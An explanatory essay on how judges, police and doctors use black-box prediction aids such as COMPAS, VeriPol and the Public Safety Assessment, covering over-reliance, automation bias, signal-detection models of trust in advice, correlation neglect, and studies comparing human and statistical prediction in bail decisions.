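# Black-box AI decision support in high-stakes judgement: fewer human errors and the risk of over-reliance

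## What black-box decision aids are and which errors are at stake

A decision aid is a system that gives a prediction or recommendation to the person making the final decision. Courts use decision aids to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, police forces have used them to pick out false statements, and doctors and child-welfare caseworkers use them to judge who is at risk. Many use black-box models, meaning that the person receiving the output cannot see how the model reached it. Such an aid may correct mistakes that people make on their own, but it may also lead them into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. Much of the research is about which effect is larger, and when.

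Bail is one of the best-studied cases. At a first hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge chooses between a signature bond (release without a deposit) and cash bail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses a trial in which the judge also received a score sheet, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), for a random selection of hearings. The PSA uses the person's age and criminal history to produce six-level scores for the risk of missing a court date and the risk of a new crime, plus a yes-or-no flag for new violent crime. A fixed formula then combines the scores with local settings, such as the county's tolerance for risk, to recommend a signature bond or cash bail, but the judge can ignore the recommendation.

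The Spanish National Police gave its officers an aid for a different problem. VeriPol was a text classifier that estimated from the wording of a robbery report how likely it was that the complainant had made the robbery up. The news site Quartz reported on a pilot in Murcia and Málaga in June 2017: after VeriPol gave a report a high probability of being false, officers questioned the claimant further, and 83% of these cases ended in closure. The flag decided nothing by itself, but it changed what the officer did next. (The police stopped using VeriPol on 21 October 2024, according to Civio's *Spanish National Police stop using Veripol* (2025).)

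In both cases a person formally makes the final decision. Leslie (2019), in *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety*, a guide for the public sector from the Alan Turing Institute, recommends including a standard disclaimer with each result. It states that the result should assist users' judgement, not replace it, and that it comes from population statistics, which do not describe the individual's actual circumstances. Whether people treat the output that way is an empirical question.

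### Two sources of opacity

A model can be a black box because it is too complicated for anyone to follow, or because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses the term for both cases, but in practice one can occur without the other.

Many algorithms are public but too complex to follow. Von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, built a lie detector from BERT, an open-source language model from Google. Anyone can download BERT, but nobody can trace by hand how the words of a statement led to the output "false statement".

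The main problem with COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, is secrecy. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, describe its documented form as a weighted sum of two age variables and a handful of subscales, which are calculated from a questionnaire with 137 variables. A patient person could follow that sum if the company published the weights, but it does not, so neither the defendant nor the judge can redo the calculation. The length of the questionnaire makes this worse. Rudin points out that if clerks mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of all questionnaires will contain at least one error, and an outsider cannot find out how the error affected the score. Even the documentation may be wrong. When Rudin and her colleagues tried to reconstruct the score from data for one Florida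 county, it did not seem to depend linearly on age, although the company had said that it did.

Secrecy and complexity also need different remedies, because publishing a system ends its secrecy but does not make it less complex. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed research on risk scores for judges in *Man and Machine*. They found that most instruments in use are old-fashioned statistical formulas, and they could identify only one deployed system that used advanced machine learning, at the Pennsylvania parole board. On their evidence, complexity is a rarer problem than secrecy in criminal courts.

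The PSA is close to an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow from input to output, because its weights are whole numbers, rounded to make scoring easy. It is hardly a black box, but it is relevant here because people can also rely too heavily on a transparent score, and studies of transparent aids help show how much of the harm comes from opacity itself.

An explanation is information shown with an output about why the model gave it, such as highlighted words or a written rationale. It differs from an interpretable model because the model that produced the output may remain opaque. Opacity also depends on the reader. *How the machine thinks* lists technical illiteracy as a separate source of opacity, alongside secrecy and the nature of machine learning. For example, a published regression formula does not help a caseworker who has never learned to read one.

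### Errors that people make without an aid

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi express the difference between a model and a judge as two functions. The model's prediction is f(X), where X is recorded information such as age, charges and criminal history. The judge's prediction is g(X, U, ε), where U is facts about the case that never reach the database, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, and ε is noise, such as the defendant's demeanour or the judge's own fatigue. The judge therefore has more information than the model, but also more sources of error.

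Some human errors consistently lean in one direction. In experiments with written cases, judges and jurors showed anchoring (a number they had seen beforehand pulled their own figure towards it), hindsight bias, and confirmation bias (reading new evidence as support for what they already believed). Written cases are a poor substitute for a hearing, but studies of real court records, where cases were assigned to judges or jurors more or less at random, also found signs of anchoring and of bias against out-groups.

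Other errors are inconsistencies. Asylum judges who draw from the same random pool of cases differ enormously in their decisions, though not all of that difference is error. In criminal cases, for example, a lenient judge may accept some new crimes in order to jail fewer harmless people, while a strict judge may prefer the reverse, and no prediction can settle that disagreement. Inconsistency within one judge's decisions is harder to defend. Some judges are more likely to rule one way if they ruled the other way in the previous case, much as a gambler expects tails after heads.

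Judges also seem to use less information than they claim. Dhami and Ayton, whose experiment Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise, found that a simple rule with only two factors gave the best fit to the bail decisions of 75.5% of their participants. (Simple rules can be surprisingly accurate, so this is a weaker charge than it sounds.)

People also tend to neglect the base rate, the share of cases in which the outcome happens at all, when they have something vivid in front of them. If one defendant in fifty goes on to commit a violent crime before trial, most defendants who show even a fairly telling warning sign will not commit one. By contrast, judgements fell below the base rate in the lie-detection experiment by von Schenk and colleagues. Participants knew that half of the statements were lies, yet without the detector they called only 19% of the statements lies. An accusation could cost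 the statement's writer a bonus, so reluctance to do harm may explain this better than poor arithmetic.

The basic case for decision aids is that a formula applies the same weights every time and, if fitted to good data, takes the base rate into account. This case depends on the data, and court records are a doubtful source because they contain arrests and convictions, while many crimes go unreported and police resources differ from place to place.

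### Errors that an aid can add

A commission error happens when a person acts on wrong advice, for example when an officer presses a real robbery victim because the software flagged the report. An omission error happens when a person misses something because the aid did not flag it, as when an invented robbery gets a low score and nobody looks at the report again. Omission errors are harder to notice because there is no advice to disagree with. COMPAS could lead judges to make them. According to Rudin, the score does not depend on how serious the current offence is, and judges are supposed to consider that themselves, but she suspects that many do not know this. A judge who assumes that a low score already accounts for the offence could leave it out of the risk estimate.

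Over-reliance means following the aid's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting the advice when it is right. Some researchers use a stricter definition of over-reliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) records each person's answer before showing the advice, and counts over-reliance only when someone switches from a right answer to follow wrong advice. If the person and the model agreed from the start, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the model. This stricter measure is practical in a laboratory but rarely possible in a courtroom, where no one records the judge's opinion before the score appears. A judge who follows a wrong score might have made the same mistake without it.

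Two tendencies make these failures more likely. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's advice over other available evidence, and it produces over-reliance. Early discussion centred on aviation, where pilots had begun to share monitoring with cockpit computers. In one experiment, every pilot who received a false automated alert to shut down an engine did so, although the same pilots insisted in interviews that they would only have reduced the power to idle. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject advice because it comes from a machine, and it produces under-reliance. The idea came from forecasting research, in which people rejected a statistical model after seeing it make a mistake, even when it made fewer mistakes than they did.

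A person who accepts neither too much nor too little advice overall can still accept wrong advice and reject right advice, so *Beyond AI advice* (2026) separates two quantities. Discrimination ability, written d′, is how well a person tells right advice from wrong advice. Response bias, written c, is the person's general readiness to accept or reject advice whatever its quality; a negative c means that the person tends to accept. A warning label that only makes users suspicious raises c and leaves d′ unchanged, so they follow less of the bad advice and also less of the good.

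### How researchers count errors

A "positive" is what the aid is meant to detect or predict, such as a lie or a new crime. The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that the aid marks as positive, and the false negative rate is the share of actual positives that it misses. At a bail hearing, a false positive means cash bail for someone who would not have committed a crime if released on a signature bond, and a false negative means a signature bond for someone who does commit one.

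According to AlgorithmWatch's *Spanish police plan to extend use of its lie-detector*, VeriPol's developers claimed that it marked 5 of 100 true complaints as false (false positives) and 11 of 100 false complaints as true (false negatives). They measured this on the same reports they used to train the model, so its error rates on new reports are probably higher.

Even taken at face value, these error rates are not enough for an officer to judge how far to trust a flag, because that also depends on the base rate, the share of all reports that are false. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 1,000 reports are false. VeriPol would flag 89 of them and 45 of the 900 true reports, so about a third of the flagged complainants would be honest. If just over half of the reports were false, as in the training data, the same error rates would mean that only about one flag in twenty fell on an honest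 person.

Accuracy, the share of all cases that the aid gets right, has a similar weakness. If fewer than 5% of defendants reoffend, a model that always predicts "no new crime" is right more than 95% of the time, even though it identifies none of the defendants who reoffend.

Most models produce a probability, and somebody has to choose the cut-off above which a case counts as high risk. A lower cut-off flags more of the people who will offend, but also wrongly flags more of those who will not. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi stress that choosing the cut-off is a question of values.

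Researchers who want to compare models without settling that question use the AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose two defendants who reoffended had scores of 8 and 4, and three who did not had 6, 3 and 2. Pairing each reoffender with each non-reoffender gives six pairs. The reoffender has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

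The AUC measures only how well a model ranks people by risk. Halving every probability the model produces leaves its AUC unchanged, but a judge who reads "20%" when the true risk is 40% is badly misinformed. Checking calibration would reveal this error. In a well-calibrated model, about 10% of people with a predicted risk of 10% reoffend. Few validation studies of court instruments report calibration.

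### The person, the model, and the two together

All these measures can apply to a person alone, a model alone, or a person who decides with the model's advice. Studies of decision aids compare these three, and a result from one comparison does not carry over to another. For example, a model may predict better than judges do but leave their decisions unchanged because they disregard it.

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) call it augmentation when a person with the model does better than the person alone, and synergy, or complementarity, when the pair does better than either alone. The accuracy figures below come from an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues discussed in the same paper.

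| Task | Person alone | Model alone | Person with model | Change against person | Change against model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +17 points |

In the hotel-review task, people using the model were 14 percentage points more accurate than people alone but 4 points less accurate than the model alone, so the result can truthfully be reported as a gain or a loss. The lie-detection experiment shows the same pattern, with accuracy of 46% for people alone, 67% for the model and 56% for people who received its prediction. Only the bird task shows complementarity. The model was right 73% of the time in both the hotel and bird tasks, which also used the same interface and participant pool, so its overall accuracy cannot explain the difference.

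The right comparison depends on which alternatives are available. A website that could remove fake reviews automatically should care about the 4 points it loses by putting a person in charge. A county that must leave bail to a judge should compare the judge's decisions with the score to those made without it.

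## When following advice helps: a simple model of reliance

How much an aid helps depends on how often the person and the model are right, and on what the person does when the two disagree. *Beyond AI advice* combines these factors in a formula for yes-or-no decisions in which the person forms an opinion, sees the advice, and then keeps the opinion or switches.

The formula uses four numbers. p_H is the person's accuracy without advice, and p_AI is the model's accuracy. The hit rate, HR, is how often the person adopts correct advice that contradicts their own judgement, and the false alarm rate, FAR, is how often they adopt incorrect advice that contradicts it. A low HR means under-reliance, and a high FAR means over-reliance.

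team accuracy = p_H·p_AI + p_H(1 − p_AI)(1 − FAR) + (1 − p_H)·p_AI·HR

The term p_H·p_AI covers cases that the person and the model both get right. The formula assumes that people never abandon an answer that matches the model's, so these cases all stay right. The middle term covers cases where the person is right, the model is wrong, and the person keeps their answer. The last term covers cases where the person is wrong, the model is right, and the person switches. Cases that both get wrong contribute nothing, because with only two possible answers they must have given the same wrong one, so there is no disagreement to make the person reconsider.

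### Beating the person and beating the model

Subtracting p_H from the formula gives the team's gain over the person alone:

gain over the person = (1 − p_H)·p_AI·HR − p_H(1 − p_AI)·FAR

This is the share of cases in which advice repairs a mistake, minus the share in which it spoils a right answer. It is positive when

HR / FAR > [p_H / (1 − p_H)] ÷ [p_AI / (1 − p_AI)]

Each bracket is the odds of being right, so someone who is right 75% of the time has odds of 3 to 1. If the person and the model are equally accurate, the right-hand side equals 1, and the team gains as long as the person adopts right advice more often than wrong advice. If the model is less accurate than the person, the person has to be better at telling right advice from wrong for the team to gain.

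Subtracting p_AI instead gives the gain over the model alone:

gain over the model = p_H(1 − p_AI)(1 − FAR) − (1 − p_H)·p_AI·(1 − HR)

Here the person's contribution is the model errors they block, minus the right advice they throw away. The team beats the model when

(1 − FAR) / (1 − HR) > [p_AI / (1 − p_AI)] ÷ [p_H / (1 − p_H)]

Complementarity requires both conditions, so the model's odds divided by the person's odds must lie between FAR/HR and (1 − FAR)/(1 − HR). If HR equals FAR, both limits are 1 and no ratio can lie between them. So a person who cannot tell right advice from wrong cannot achieve complementarity, at least under this formula.

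### A worked example

Suppose a doctor is right 75% of the time, and when she disagrees with an AI model, she adopts its advice in 34% of cases where it is right and 20% of cases where it is wrong (roughly the averages measured across ten datasets). The model is right 87% of the time on cases like those in its training data. Out of 1,000 such cases, both are right in about 652. In another 98, the doctor is right and the model is wrong, and she keeps her answer in 78. In 218, she is wrong and the model is right, but she switches in only 74. She therefore makes about 804 right decisions, compared with 750 without the model and 870 if she had accepted all its advice.

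Now suppose the hospital also uses the aid on unfamiliar cases, perhaps images from a new scanner, where it is right only 55% of the time.

| Who decides | Familiar cases | Unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Doctor with the aid | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Full deference to the aid | 0.87 | 0.55 |

On unfamiliar cases the doctor prevents most of the damage that full deference would do, although she still does slightly worse than she would with no aid. At these rates complementarity occurs only if the model's accuracy is between about 64% and 78%, and its accuracy is outside that range for both kinds of case.

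If a share q of all cases is unfamiliar, full deference scores 0.87 − 0.32q and the doctor with the aid scores about 0.804 − 0.075q. Full deference therefore scores higher unless about 27% or more of the cases are unfamiliar. That would be a large share for a hospital to send to a model that scores 0.55 on them, little better than chance.

The example assumes that the doctor treats advice the same way on familiar and unfamiliar cases. If she could recognise the unfamiliar ones, she could decide those alone and follow the aid on the rest. With 27% of cases unfamiliar, she would then be right 84% of the time, compared with 78% if she always followed the aid or always decided alone.

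### Discrimination, bias and opacity

The two rates convert into discrimination ability and response bias:

d′ = z(HR) − z(FAR)

c = −½ [z(HR) + z(FAR)]

The function z turns a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 34% becomes −0.41 and 20% becomes −0.84. The doctor's d′ is therefore 0.43, which means she has a slight ability to tell good advice from bad. Her c is 0.63, which means she is reluctant to follow advice of either kind.

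With the 87% model, her reluctance lowers her accuracy the most. If she kept the same d′ but chose the best possible c, she would accept 98% of the right advice that contradicted her and 95% of the wrong advice. Her accuracy would rise to 87.1%, barely above the model's, but if she accepted advice as readily on unfamiliar cases, her accuracy there would be 56%. If she stayed as reluctant, her d′ would have to rise to about 1.7, four times its present value, for her to match the model on familiar cases.

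Opacity could affect either number. It could lower d′ by hiding signs that advice is bad. A radiologist who saw that a cancer warning rested on a smudge at the edge of the image would reject it, but she couldn't tell that from the word "suspicious" alone. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) also treats monitoring AI as a signal-detection task, and it lists poorly designed interfaces and too little time among the things that impede detection. Those would also hinder someone using a transparent score.

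Opacity could also raise or lower c. Some people may distrust a machine that gives no reasons, while others may think it more objective than it is. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) lists the opacity of automated processes among the things that can produce too much trust. It cites an experiment in which 84 students judged identical reasoning more objective and rational when they believed it came from an expert system rather than a human adviser. But c can also change without any change in what people believe about the machine. In a Canadian survey the paper also cites, many judges and lawyers did not think tools like COMPAS were especially reliable, but preferred to use them because doing so reduced their own professional risk.

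Opacity may also do neither, if the user would have ignored the missing information or could not have understood it. *Beyond AI advice* compared aids with and without explanations and found no clear pattern in d′ or c. This is only indirect evidence about opacity, because a model that comes with explanations can still be a black box.

### Errors of unequal cost

The formula treats every mistake as equally bad. Two doctors could each get 200 of 1,000 cases wrong, one with 150 false alarms and 50 missed cancers, the other with 50 false alarms and 150 missed cancers. If a missed cancer is five times as harmful as a false alarm, the second doctor's mistakes do twice as much harm as the first's (800 units versus 400), although both doctors are equally accurate.

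Sensible reliance also depends on whether one kind of error is more harmful than the other. A doctor may reasonably accept "cancer" from a mediocre aid but double-check its "no cancer" advice. A single HR and a single FAR cannot represent that policy. The formula would need separate rates for the two kinds of advice, the share of patients who have cancer, and a weight for the harm from each error.

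### Errors that the person and the model share

The formula also assumes that the doctor's and the model's mistakes are independent, so the model is no more likely to fail on cases that the doctor finds hard. This assumption is doubtful if both use the same blurred scan. In the worked example, independence implies that both are wrong in about 3% of familiar cases, so a doctor who always knew when to follow the model's advice would be right 97% of the time. If half of the model's errors fell on cases she also got wrong, this upper limit would drop to 93.5%.

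The data behind *Beyond AI advice* suggest that errors do overlap. The model was right in 77% of cases. It disagreed with the person and was right in 21%, and it disagreed and was wrong in 13%. That leaves about 10% of cases in which both were wrong, where independent errors would give about 7%. (Some of this gap may come only from pooling easy tasks with hard ones.)

Another problem is that shared evidence makes agreement look more informative than it is. Suppose a doctor starts with even odds that a patient has a disease. A scan triples the odds and the patient's history divides them by four, which leaves 3 to 4, so she leans against the disease. Her AI aid, using only the same scan, gives odds of 3 to 1 in favour. If she treats this as fresh evidence and triples her odds again, she arrives at 9 to 4 and changes her mind. Her new odds are wrong because they count the scan twice, even though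 the aid read it correctly.

Economists use the term "correlation neglect" for treating overlapping evidence as if it were independent. The problem is older than modern AI. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) mentions a 1985 signal-detection analysis by Sorkin and Woods in which a human and an automated monitor watch partly correlated channels.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) splits the effect of an aid into the value of what it adds to the person's own knowledge, minus a penalty for using it badly. Extra information can harm only people who weigh it imperfectly, since someone who weighed it perfectly would give worthless information no weight. The split also explains why an aid's accuracy is a poor guide to its usefulness. A highly accurate aid that repeats what the doctor already knows adds almost nothing.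 But with a very rare disease, the doctor's evidence and the aid's may together justify treatment when neither would be enough alone.

In a follow-up that the press reported in late 2026, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, derive the conditions under which double-counting does harm. They sum up each side's evidence as a log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how much more probable the evidence is if the answer is yes than if it is no. The person adds the two ratios, each with some weight, and answers yes if the total is positive. Two further quantities matter:

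- λ, the overlap, is the share of the aid's evidence that the person already has.
- β, trust, multiplies the aid's evidence; at 1 the person applies no discount, and below 1 the person under-trusts it.

Someone who ignores the overlap completely gives the aid the weight β whatever λ is. Such a person does worse with a weak aid than with none whenever λ is greater than 1 − β/2, which with full trust means an overlap of more than one half. With full trust and an overlap of 90%, the aid helps only if it carries at least 80% as much evidence as the person does. Once it carries about 107% as much, the aid alone does better than the person using it. Complementarity is possible only between these two levels.

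Lower trust makes this kind of harm less likely. At β = 0.5, the overlap must exceed three quarters before a weak aid does harm. On this theory, training a county's judges to put more trust in a largely redundant score could make their decisions worse. Too little trust is a problem when the aid is strong, because the aid alone outperforms the team sooner.

For a person who is right 76% of the time alone, with full trust and an overlap of 90%, the group's accuracy formula gives a small loss of at most about one percentage point. The person would also be more confident, however. According to Infobae's *El MIT creó un modelo que predice cuándo la IA mejora* (2026), Bennouna compared the effect to an echo chamber, because an AI that repeats someone's thinking strengthens the belief without adding evidence.

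Kong and colleagues reanalysed their own experiment, in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then after seeing a response from GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b. Accuracy rose from 61% to 82%, but the workers mostly under-trusted the AI, giving its evidence about a quarter of the weight it deserved. With GPT-4o they reached 85.1%, while GPT-4o alone scored 88.4%. Complete correlation neglect did not fit the data, but this was a weak test because the estimated overlap was only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama.

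The researchers then simulated a rule that chose whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the worker's stated confidence and the AI's record on the question. The rule followed GPT-4o in 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the workers, and raised accuracy by 2.6 points. A similar rule for Llama was 1.4 points less accurate than the workers. The researchers attribute the workers' advantage to their ability to read the AI's answer and judge its reasoning, which the rule could not do. If so, access to the reasoning helped people most when the AI was weak.

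Answering exam questions is very different from deciding bail, and the researchers warn that their estimates may not carry over to medicine or hiring. Amin and colleagues cite some evidence from a hospital task, a study by Agarwal and others in which AI predictions worsened radiologists' diagnoses under some conditions because the radiologists combined the predictions badly with what they already knew.

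A black box could make double-counting more likely, because a user who does not know what went into the advice cannot tell how much of it is new. Listing the inputs may be enough to fix this, even if the weights stay secret. A judge would then know that the score already includes the defendant's age and past convictions.

### Why people check a reliable aid less

The worked example keeps HR and FAR fixed, but both will probably rise as an aid improves, because checking its output becomes less useful. If a doctor checks every output of a model that is right 87% of the time, about one check in eight can reveal an error. At 99% accuracy, only one in a hundred can, and each check takes as long as before. Unless the remaining errors are much more harmful, it makes sense for her to check less.

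People describe their own behaviour in roughly these terms. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said they adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. One resumed checking after the AI cited a nonexistent article. But participants also recalled lapses they had not noticed at the time, so not all of the decline in checking was deliberate.

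People who keep checking may also get worse at it. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research showing that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets. It also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI gets more accurate. A better aid can also attract more work. If applications triple while the error rate halves, harmful approvals rise by 50%.

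Skill can decline too. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models a workplace where people learn from the AI's failures and forget through disuse. The share of cases they must handle themselves to keep their skill constant is γ/(φπ + γ), where π is the AI's failure rate, φ the speed of learning and γ the speed of forgetting. If the two speeds are equal, people must handle 88% of cases themselves when the AI fails 13% of the time, and 99% when it fails 1% of the time. These figures assume that people learn only from the AI's failures. In an extension of the model where people also learn by checking correct outputs, they can handle fewer cases themselves and still keep their skill.

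Accuracy can rise even when vigilance falls. Suppose the doctor's aid improves to 95% accuracy, and she relaxes until, when it contradicts her, she adopts 90% of its right advice and 80% of its wrong advice. She now blocks only a fifth of the errors she could have blocked, yet her accuracy rises from 80% to 93%. But the aid alone would score 95%, so her review now makes the result slightly worse.

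### Is deferring to a better judge a mistake?

If following the aid is often the more accurate policy, it is not obvious what is wrong with automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues first distinguish two kinds. In weak automation bias, a person follows the aid without looking at accessible evidence against its advice. They regard this as negligence, but excuse people whose workload made checking impossible. In strong automation bias, the person has seen the contrary evidence and follows the aid anyway.

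Their main example of strong automation bias is an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 67 of 560 estimates made with AI assistance, the experts replaced their own assessment with the AI's. This improved the estimate 29 times and worsened it 38 times. The philosophers count those 38 cases as automation bias.

The experts may have been deferring rationally. The experiment did not control for their confidence, and someone who is unsure of her own estimate and has seen the AI do well has a reason to follow it. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do, regardless of the user's self-confidence. In their example, a loan officer judges an applicant creditworthy, without much confidence, and then accepts the AI's "high risk" rating. His low confidence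 does not make his deference reasonable, because he knows that the AI's data under-represent people with irregular gig-work income, like this applicant.

The loan officer example is convincing, but it doesn't show that people trust an aid too much whenever following it leads to an error. In the worked example, when the doctor and her aid disagree, the aid is right 69% of the time on familiar cases and 29% of the time on unfamiliar ones. The loan officer ignores a specific reason to think that his case is unfamiliar. A doctor with no such reason should usually follow the aid, even against her own judgement, and she will still be wrong in 31% of those disagreements. Picking out those errors afterwards would not show that she trusted the aid too much. Nor do the 38 worsened estimates show too much trust, especially as chance could easily produce a split of 38 to 29.

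Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational when a system reliably and significantly outperforms people on tasks they cannot verify, or cannot verify in a reasonable time. Their remaining objections to strong automation bias are mostly ethical. One concerns autonomy. A radiologist who believes that a nodule is dangerous, but discharges the patient because the system called it benign, acts against her own belief. They concede that this argument fails if she also believes, on reflection, that the system is the better judge. They then make the weaker claim that a person who keeps deferring as errors accumulate, without ever trusting the system less, is no longer properly revising her beliefs. They also argue that institutions can weaken people's sense that they are entitled to decide, for example by demanding a long justification for every departure from the advice.

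Their other argument is about what a decision-maker owes to the person affected. They say that where life or liberty is at stake, a human is there to weigh the reasons in the particular case. The system's being usually right is a reason to trust it, but not a fact about the particular patient or defendant. They even hold that an error caused by deferring to the system for that reason is morally more troubling than the same error made by a machine with explicit authority to decide.

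A patient could answer that she would rather have the right diagnosis than a doctor who had thought about it independently. In the worked example, leaving familiar cases to the doctor's judgement produces about 66 more wrong decisions per 1,000 than full deference. The duty to exercise judgement does not strictly require these extra errors, because a doctor may weigh the advice and then follow it. But a doctor using a black-box model cannot examine its reasons for a particular patient, so she has little to weigh except her own evidence and the model's track record. Opacity therefore makes the duty harder to fulfil, even if it does not change her d′ or c.

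## Risk prediction compared with judges on past cases

The formula for team accuracy starts from how often the person and the model are each right alone. Psychologists were estimating both for predictions about people long before machine learning. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl (1954) gathered about twenty studies that compared the forecasts of clinicians and other professionals with those of a simple formula, on questions such as who would break parole or do well in training. The formula did at least as well in almost all of them. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) pooled 136 comparisons in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and professionals in 6% to 16%. More experienced professionals did no better against the formulas, and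 professionals did relatively worse when they had interview material.

Inconsistency probably explains the result for interviews, which seems odd because an interview adds information. Suppose a formula's predictions correlate at 0.40 with what people go on to do (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). A parole officer knows more than the formula, and her predictions would correlate at 0.50 if she weighed everything the same way each time. But when she rates the same file twice, her two ratings correlate at only 0.50. Random variation multiplies her accuracy by the square root of the correlation between her ratings, which lowers it to 0.50 × √0.50, or about 0.35. She therefore does worse than the formula despite knowing more. To match it, her ratings of the same file would have to correlate at 0.64.

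Meehl also described a case in which an expert should do better than a formula. A formula may predict from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, but it doesn't account for the leg he broke this morning. An expert who overrides the formula only for facts this decisive will improve on it. But a judge at a bail hearing can mistake a defendant's sullen manner for such a fact.

### The New York bail simulation

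In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) compared a model's predictions with judges' decisions in New York City bail cases from 2008 to 2013. The model used gradient-boosted decision trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. This complexity makes the model a black box. Its inputs were facts that the judges also had at the hearing, such as the defendant's age, charges and criminal record.

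Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) explain in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* that judges in New York City had to predict whether a defendant would fail to appear in court. State law limited them to that risk, so the main outcome in the simulation is a missed court date, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "crime" for short.

Some of the judges' decisions look like plain mistakes. Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released missed court. But to judge whether the model would have done better overall, we would need to know what the jailed defendants would have done if released, which nobody observed. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem because the judge's decision determines which cases have an observed outcome.

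The missing outcomes for jailed defendants can make a model look better than it is. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. A judge releases the 60 who came to court with a supportive family and jails the other 40. Nine of the 60 miss their court date, so a model fitted to released defendants estimates a 15% risk for everyone with this record. If 16 of the jailed defendants would also have missed court, the true risk is 25%. A simulation that released all 100 would predict 15 missed dates instead of 25, so the judge's caution would look like an error.

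Kleinberg and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using differences in leniency between judges. Which judge heard a case depended largely on who was on duty, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. Suppose the lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and the strict judges release 80. The model then jails the 10 of the lenient judges' 90 with the highest predicted risk. The lenient judges actually released the other 80, so their outcomes are on record. If 12 of them missed court, compared with 15 of the 80 whom the strict judges released, the model chose the extra 10 to jail better than the strict judges did.

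On the real data, the model chose better. The additional people the strict judges jailed came from all levels of predicted risk, not only from the next-riskiest defendants.

This test does not rely on guesses about unseen outcomes, but it can only show the effect of jailing more people than the lenient judges did, since nobody knows what would have happened if the people those judges jailed had been released. The model also gets some human help. In the example, lenient judges picked the first 10 people to jail, perhaps using things they noticed in the courtroom, and the model picked only the next 10. Crediting the whole improvement to the model requires assuming that lenient judges are no better than strict ones at reading such signs.

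The best-known results come from a broader simulation that ranks all defendants by predicted risk and releases those with the lowest risk until it reaches a chosen release rate. It estimates outcomes for defendants who were jailed from those of released defendants with similar records. This policy would have reduced missed court dates by up to 24.7% at the judges' own release rate, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing missed court dates. These are two ends of a range, so a city could not achieve both in full. Kleinberg and colleagues also report that a policy could achieve such gains while reducing racial disparities in who goes to jail.

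Part of the model's advantage probably came from consistency. The researchers trained a second model on the judges' decisions to predict what judges would usually do given the recorded facts of a case. Ranking defendants by this model's predictions gave better results than the judges' own decisions. If the judges had departed from their usual practice mostly because of real insight into individual defendants, the second model should have done worse than they did.

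However, New York never tried the simulated policy. The simulation assumes that courts would follow the ranking, but judges who receive a score often depart from it. It also assumes that jailed defendants resemble released ones with the same recorded facts, which the family-support example gives reason to doubt. It treats release as the judge's decision, although many New York defendants were in jail because they could not pay the bail a judge had set. Finally, a model fitted to cases from 2008 to 2013 might become less accurate as the law, policing and the people arrested changed.

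The judges may also have wanted something other than the fewest missed court dates. Comparing model and judge at the same release rate removes disagreement about how many people to jail, but a judge might still prefer to release a mother of three over a slightly safer defendant with no dependants. Rambachan therefore tested whether any consistent set of preferences, combined with accurate beliefs about risk, could explain a judge's decisions. He estimates that at least 20% of New York judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, as Courthouse News reported in *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. This is a minimum, so other judges may make such mistakes too, but it is a more cautious claim than the simulation's average gain might suggest.

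### Laypeople, two facts and COMPAS

One way to justify a risk score is to show that it predicts reoffending better than judges do, but COMPAS had trouble doing better than people with no legal training. For *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) wrote short descriptions of 1,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida, each giving seven facts about age, sex, the current charge and previous offences. They showed 50 descriptions to each of 400 people recruited online and asked whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. The COMPAS questionnaire is much longer and, according to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, also asks whether the defendant's parents ever went to jail and how many of the defendant's friends use illegal drugs.

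The participants averaged 62.1% accuracy. Pooling their answers for each defendant raised this to 67%, compared with 65.2% for COMPAS on the same people, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). Pooling probably helped because individual quirks partly cancel out, which is also why formulas beat inconsistent experts.

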